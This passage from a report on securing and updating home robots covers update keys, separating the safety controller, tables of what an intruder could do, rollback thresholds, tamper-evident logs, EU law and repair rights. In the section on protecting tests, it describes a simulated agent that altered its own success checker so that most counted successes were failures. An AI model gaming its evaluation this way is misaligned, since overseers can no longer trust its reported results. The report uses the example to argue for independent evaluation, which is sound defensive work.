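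| Safety firmware | Safety engineers | Two of three safety keys and the button | No |
| Release keys | Holders of the release root keys | Three of five release root keys | Yes |
| Safety keys | Holders of the safety root keys | Three of five safety root keys and the button | No |

The owner can postpone any update. The release team still controls updates to the drive firmware because that firmware needs frequent changes, and the safety controller checks the firmware's results from outside by measuring current and speed.

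The next table shows what an intruder could do to this version of the robot.

| What the intruder controls | What they could still do | What they couldn't do |
|---|---|---|
| One robot's main computer | Drive into people at up to 0.5 m/s, push with 80 N, misuse the arm, spy through the cameras, block updates | Raise the limits, or disable the bumper or stop button |
| The cloud account | Send such commands to every robot, withhold updates, stop the whole fleet | Install their own software or loosen a limit |
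| One release key | Nothing without a second key | Install their own software |
| Two release keys and the cloud account | Replace the learned model and motion software in every robot | Change the safety controller |
| Two safety keys and the cloud account | Replace the safety firmware wherever someone presses the button | Exceed about 0.6 m/s or 100 N of sustained push from the wheels |

The redesign limits only speed and force, so a hijacked robot would still be dangerous. New motion software on 100,000 robots could make them pour boiling water on people at a modest speed, and a force limit chosen for a padded hand gives little protection once the hand holds a knife. The security of the main computer therefore remains important.

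### Approving a change

Separate approvers help only if they understand what they are signing. Suppose release 13 gives the learned controller a larger network and doesn't touch the safety controller. The maker still has to find out which safety claims the new network affects, a step engineers call impact analysis.

Luo and colleagues list typical ways that safeguards depend on other software. A new control model can exceed the speeds or delays that a safeguard was designed for, and a change to memory or recovery routines can leave the robot in a state it can't safely exit. They recommend recording what changed, which safeguard depends on it, what engineers rechecked and which hazards remain.

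In a hypothetical example from *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), a camera update leaves a robot's success rate at 96 percent, but the slowest 1 percent of its control cycles now take at least 128 milliseconds instead of 72, against a deadline of 100. At 0.5 metres per second, the extra 56 milliseconds add nearly 3 centimetres of travel before the robot reacts. The paper recommends that, without waiting for a collision, operators restrict the robot's motion, halt the release and restore the last validated combination of firmware, model and calibration.

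Regression tests repeat old tests to check whether something that used to work has stopped working. As *Physical AI* advises, engineers should test the new model together with its monitor, filter and fallback. They should also compare results case by case. If the old model handled 290 of 300 dangerous scenes and the new one handles 294, the average has improved. But if the new model fails three scenes that the old one handled, the maker has introduced three new dangers into homes.

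There is some evidence that such checks help. In one simulated study that Luo and colleagues cite, accepting every revision from a software agent made a robot worse within a few rounds, while keeping only revisions that beat the current version raised its success rate from 51 to 67 percent. A strict rule can also block useful changes. In a simple simulated pushing task, one cautious rule blocked every update, and in separate runs the robot learned more when it accepted them all. These studies measured task success, so they provide little evidence about injuries.

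The tests also need protection from the people and programs being tested. In another simulation, an agent saved its own program for recognising success. Of the 699 later attempts that the program counted as successes, 91 percent were failures. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) call for an independent evaluator that the improvement process can't read, train on or modify. In a company, this means the developers of release 13 don't choose its pass mark, and the reviewer sees the raw results and can refuse to sign.

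A staged release needs a preset threshold for returning to the previous release. Suppose the example robots normally have one safety stop per 1,000 hours. The maker sends release 13 to 1,000 robots for a day, expects 24 stops, and has the robots return to release 12 automatically if the total reaches 40. If the new release doesn't change the rate of stops and the stops are independent, the chance of reaching 40 is about 0.2 percent. If it doubles the rate, the chance is about 89 percent. Going back can't undo harm already done, such as a broken vase or a burned hand, which is a reason to start with few robots.

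Car makers already have to manage their updates under UN Regulation 156. *Physical AI* treats this as a precedent for robots, though the regulation doesn't automatically apply to them.

The log of changes should be on the safety controller, where an intruder on the main computer can't rewrite it. Each entry can include a hash of the previous one:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Changing an old entry changes every later hash. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the robot should send its latest hash to the maker and to an outside organisation once a day. At 32 bytes each, the fleet's hashes total 3.2 megabytes a day. An intruder could block the message, but its absence would be a warning.

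The entries must identify the exact model version that was running. *ICAN-Deploy* (2026), a method for trial releases on robot agents, keeps an agent's identifying hash the same throughout a trial. This makes the agent easier to track, but after an accident, investigators also need to know which version was controlling the robot.

Logs on robots can't reveal an update signature that hasn't been used yet. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* notes that it is trivial to prove an update was signed, but proving an update wasn't signed would probably require hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds the key. The robot's maker should therefore keep the keys in devices that count the signatures they make.

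The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) lets users opt out of the recording of security-related activity, but the Machinery Regulation's duty to collect evidence of interventions has no opt-out. A maker covered by both needs two logs, or one log with a part that the owner can't turn off.

### Patching and revalidation

These designs make the safety layer slow to repair. The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", and few places are worse for a long delay than the safety controller. *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* calls this the central unresolved tension in its field, because a patch may affect the safety case but slow recertification may leave known flaws exposed. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) makes the same argument about robots, since attackers need less and less time to exploit a published flaw, while repairs can go only as fast as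 safety recertification. It proposes a defensive AI agent that continually tests the fleet. If that agent could also change keys and settings, it would have a great deal of update authority and would need the same limits as any other holder of that authority.

Cars provide some field experience. *Patchlings* (Liu, Kulandaivel and colleagues, 2026) reports that updates to safety-related car controllers often need months of revalidation. It also cites figures showing that software problems accounted for 46 percent of US vehicle recalls in 2024 and affected 13.4 million vehicles. But releasing updates quickly is also risky. *A Mapping Analysis of Requirements Between the CRA and the GDPR* (2025) notes that annual surveys have found faulty updates to be relatively common in some industries.

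The conflict is smaller on a robot with a well-separated safety controller. Most urgent patches will be for the main computer, which has the network connections, the cameras and nearly all the code. The release team can patch that computer the same day. The safety controller has no internet connection of its own and runs a small program, so it should need fewer patches. It will still need some, for example if it mishandles a malformed message from the main computer.

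The next table compares ways to repair the safety controllers in all 100,000 robots. The figures are illustrative assumptions and leave out the cost of developing and testing the repair.

| Route | Assumptions | Time | Cost | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall to a depot | 500 robots a day, €120 each | 200 working days | €12 million | Owners are without their robots |
| Service visits | 40 technicians, 8 visits a day each, €90 a visit | 313 working days | €9 million | Technicians need access to homes |
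| Signed update that the owner installs with the button | 70% of owners do it within a month; 5% phone for help at €10 a call | One month for 70,000 robots | €50,000 | 30,000 robots remain unpatched |
| Signed update without the button | All robots are online | Days | Very little | A thief with the safety keys could use the same route |

The best design is probably a small safety layer that the maker can update, above a hardware limit that it can't change. On the first night, the maker remotely lowers every robot's speed limit to 0.2 metres per second, which reduces the maximum energy from 3.75 joules to 0.6. Owners then have a reason to install the repair with the button, because doing so restores normal speed. Technicians visit the remaining 30,000 homes, which takes 94 working days and costs €2.7 million.

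This plan fails if the flaw is in the code that enforces the lower limit. The hardware ceiling of 0.6 metres per second would then be the only speed limit left, and the maker might have to tell owners to switch the robot off. A worn brake or a faulty battery needs a repair visit or a recall in any case.

Liu and colleagues offer another way to shorten revalidation. Before the sale, engineers place small hooks in the controller's code. A later patch can run at a hook or replace a whole section there, but only for tasks named in advance and within processor time already reserved for it, so engineers have less to recheck. On a car-grade circuit board, a patch added about 3.3 to 3.9 microseconds each time it ran, and the firmware grew by 6 to 7 percent. The delay would hardly matter to a safety controller designed to receive a message every 20 milliseconds. The method has no safety certification,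 and the saving in revalidation time is inferred from its design. On a robot, the safety keys and the button would also have to protect the hooks, or the hooks would become an easier way to change the speed limit.

It isn't settled whether EU law permits the button. The Cyber Resilience Act requires automatic security updates only "where applicable", and its preamble says users should be able to approve installation as a final step. A maker could argue that automatic installation isn't applicable to a safety controller if the main computer updates itself. The Commission's guidance of 27 July 2026 is non-binding (Jones Day, 2026), but authorities are expected to consult it.

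That guidance also affects the cost of a patch. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that even a security update may be a substantial modification if it creates risks the maker didn't foresee, for example by adding an interface that outsiders can reach. The law firm Linklaters says an earlier draft allowed makers to reuse existing tests for the unchanged parts of a product. A separate safety controller makes it easier to reuse tests, because after most releases the maker can show that the controller's firmware is identical to the tested version.

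### The owner's control and the maker's locks

Owners have good reasons to want access, such as replacing a worn motor without paying the maker's prices, removing a feature that sends video to the cloud, or keeping the robot working after support ends. Makers also have good reasons to lock their robots. They may be liable for injuries, they want to protect trade secrets, and a careless modification can hurt a visitor who never agreed to it.

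Separating the safety controller from the main computer removes part of the conflict. If the example robot's safety controller still stops the wheels at 0.5 metres per second whatever runs on the main computer, an owner could have full control of that computer while the hard limits stayed in place. The maker would then have a weaker safety reason to prevent owners from installing their own software there, though it could still reasonably object that home-made software might misuse the arm within those limits.

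Repairs that involve the safety controller are harder. Suppose an independent repairer fits wheels with a radius of 0.12 metres. The safety controller is still set for 0.1, so the robot can reach 0.6 metres per second before the controller stops it. Entering the larger radius is a tightening, so the repairer can do it without the maker. Changing back to the smaller radius after refitting the original wheels would be a loosening, so it would need an approved file and the button. The maker could publish signed files for the standard parts so that repairers wouldn't need its permission for each job.

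Spare parts can also create legal work. According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the Commission's guidance, the Cyber Resilience Act exempts identical spare parts supplied for repair, but treats a connected part that differs from the original as a product in its own right. A company that substantially modifies a robot without affecting the security of the whole takes on duties only for the part it modified. That is reasonable for a repairer who fits a new gripper, but it may discourage small workshops once original parts are no longer available.

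The Act's preamble encourages makers to consider releasing the source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that will continue to fix vulnerabilities. Source code alone wouldn't help owners of the example robot, because secure boot would reject anything they built from it. The maker would also have to sign a final release that lets someone physically present at the robot add a new trusted key for the main computer. The safety firmware could keep its old keys, with an outside testing company holding enough of them to approve an urgent repair. If the maker went bankrupt before making these arrangements, nobody could patch the main computer, but the speed limit would still work.
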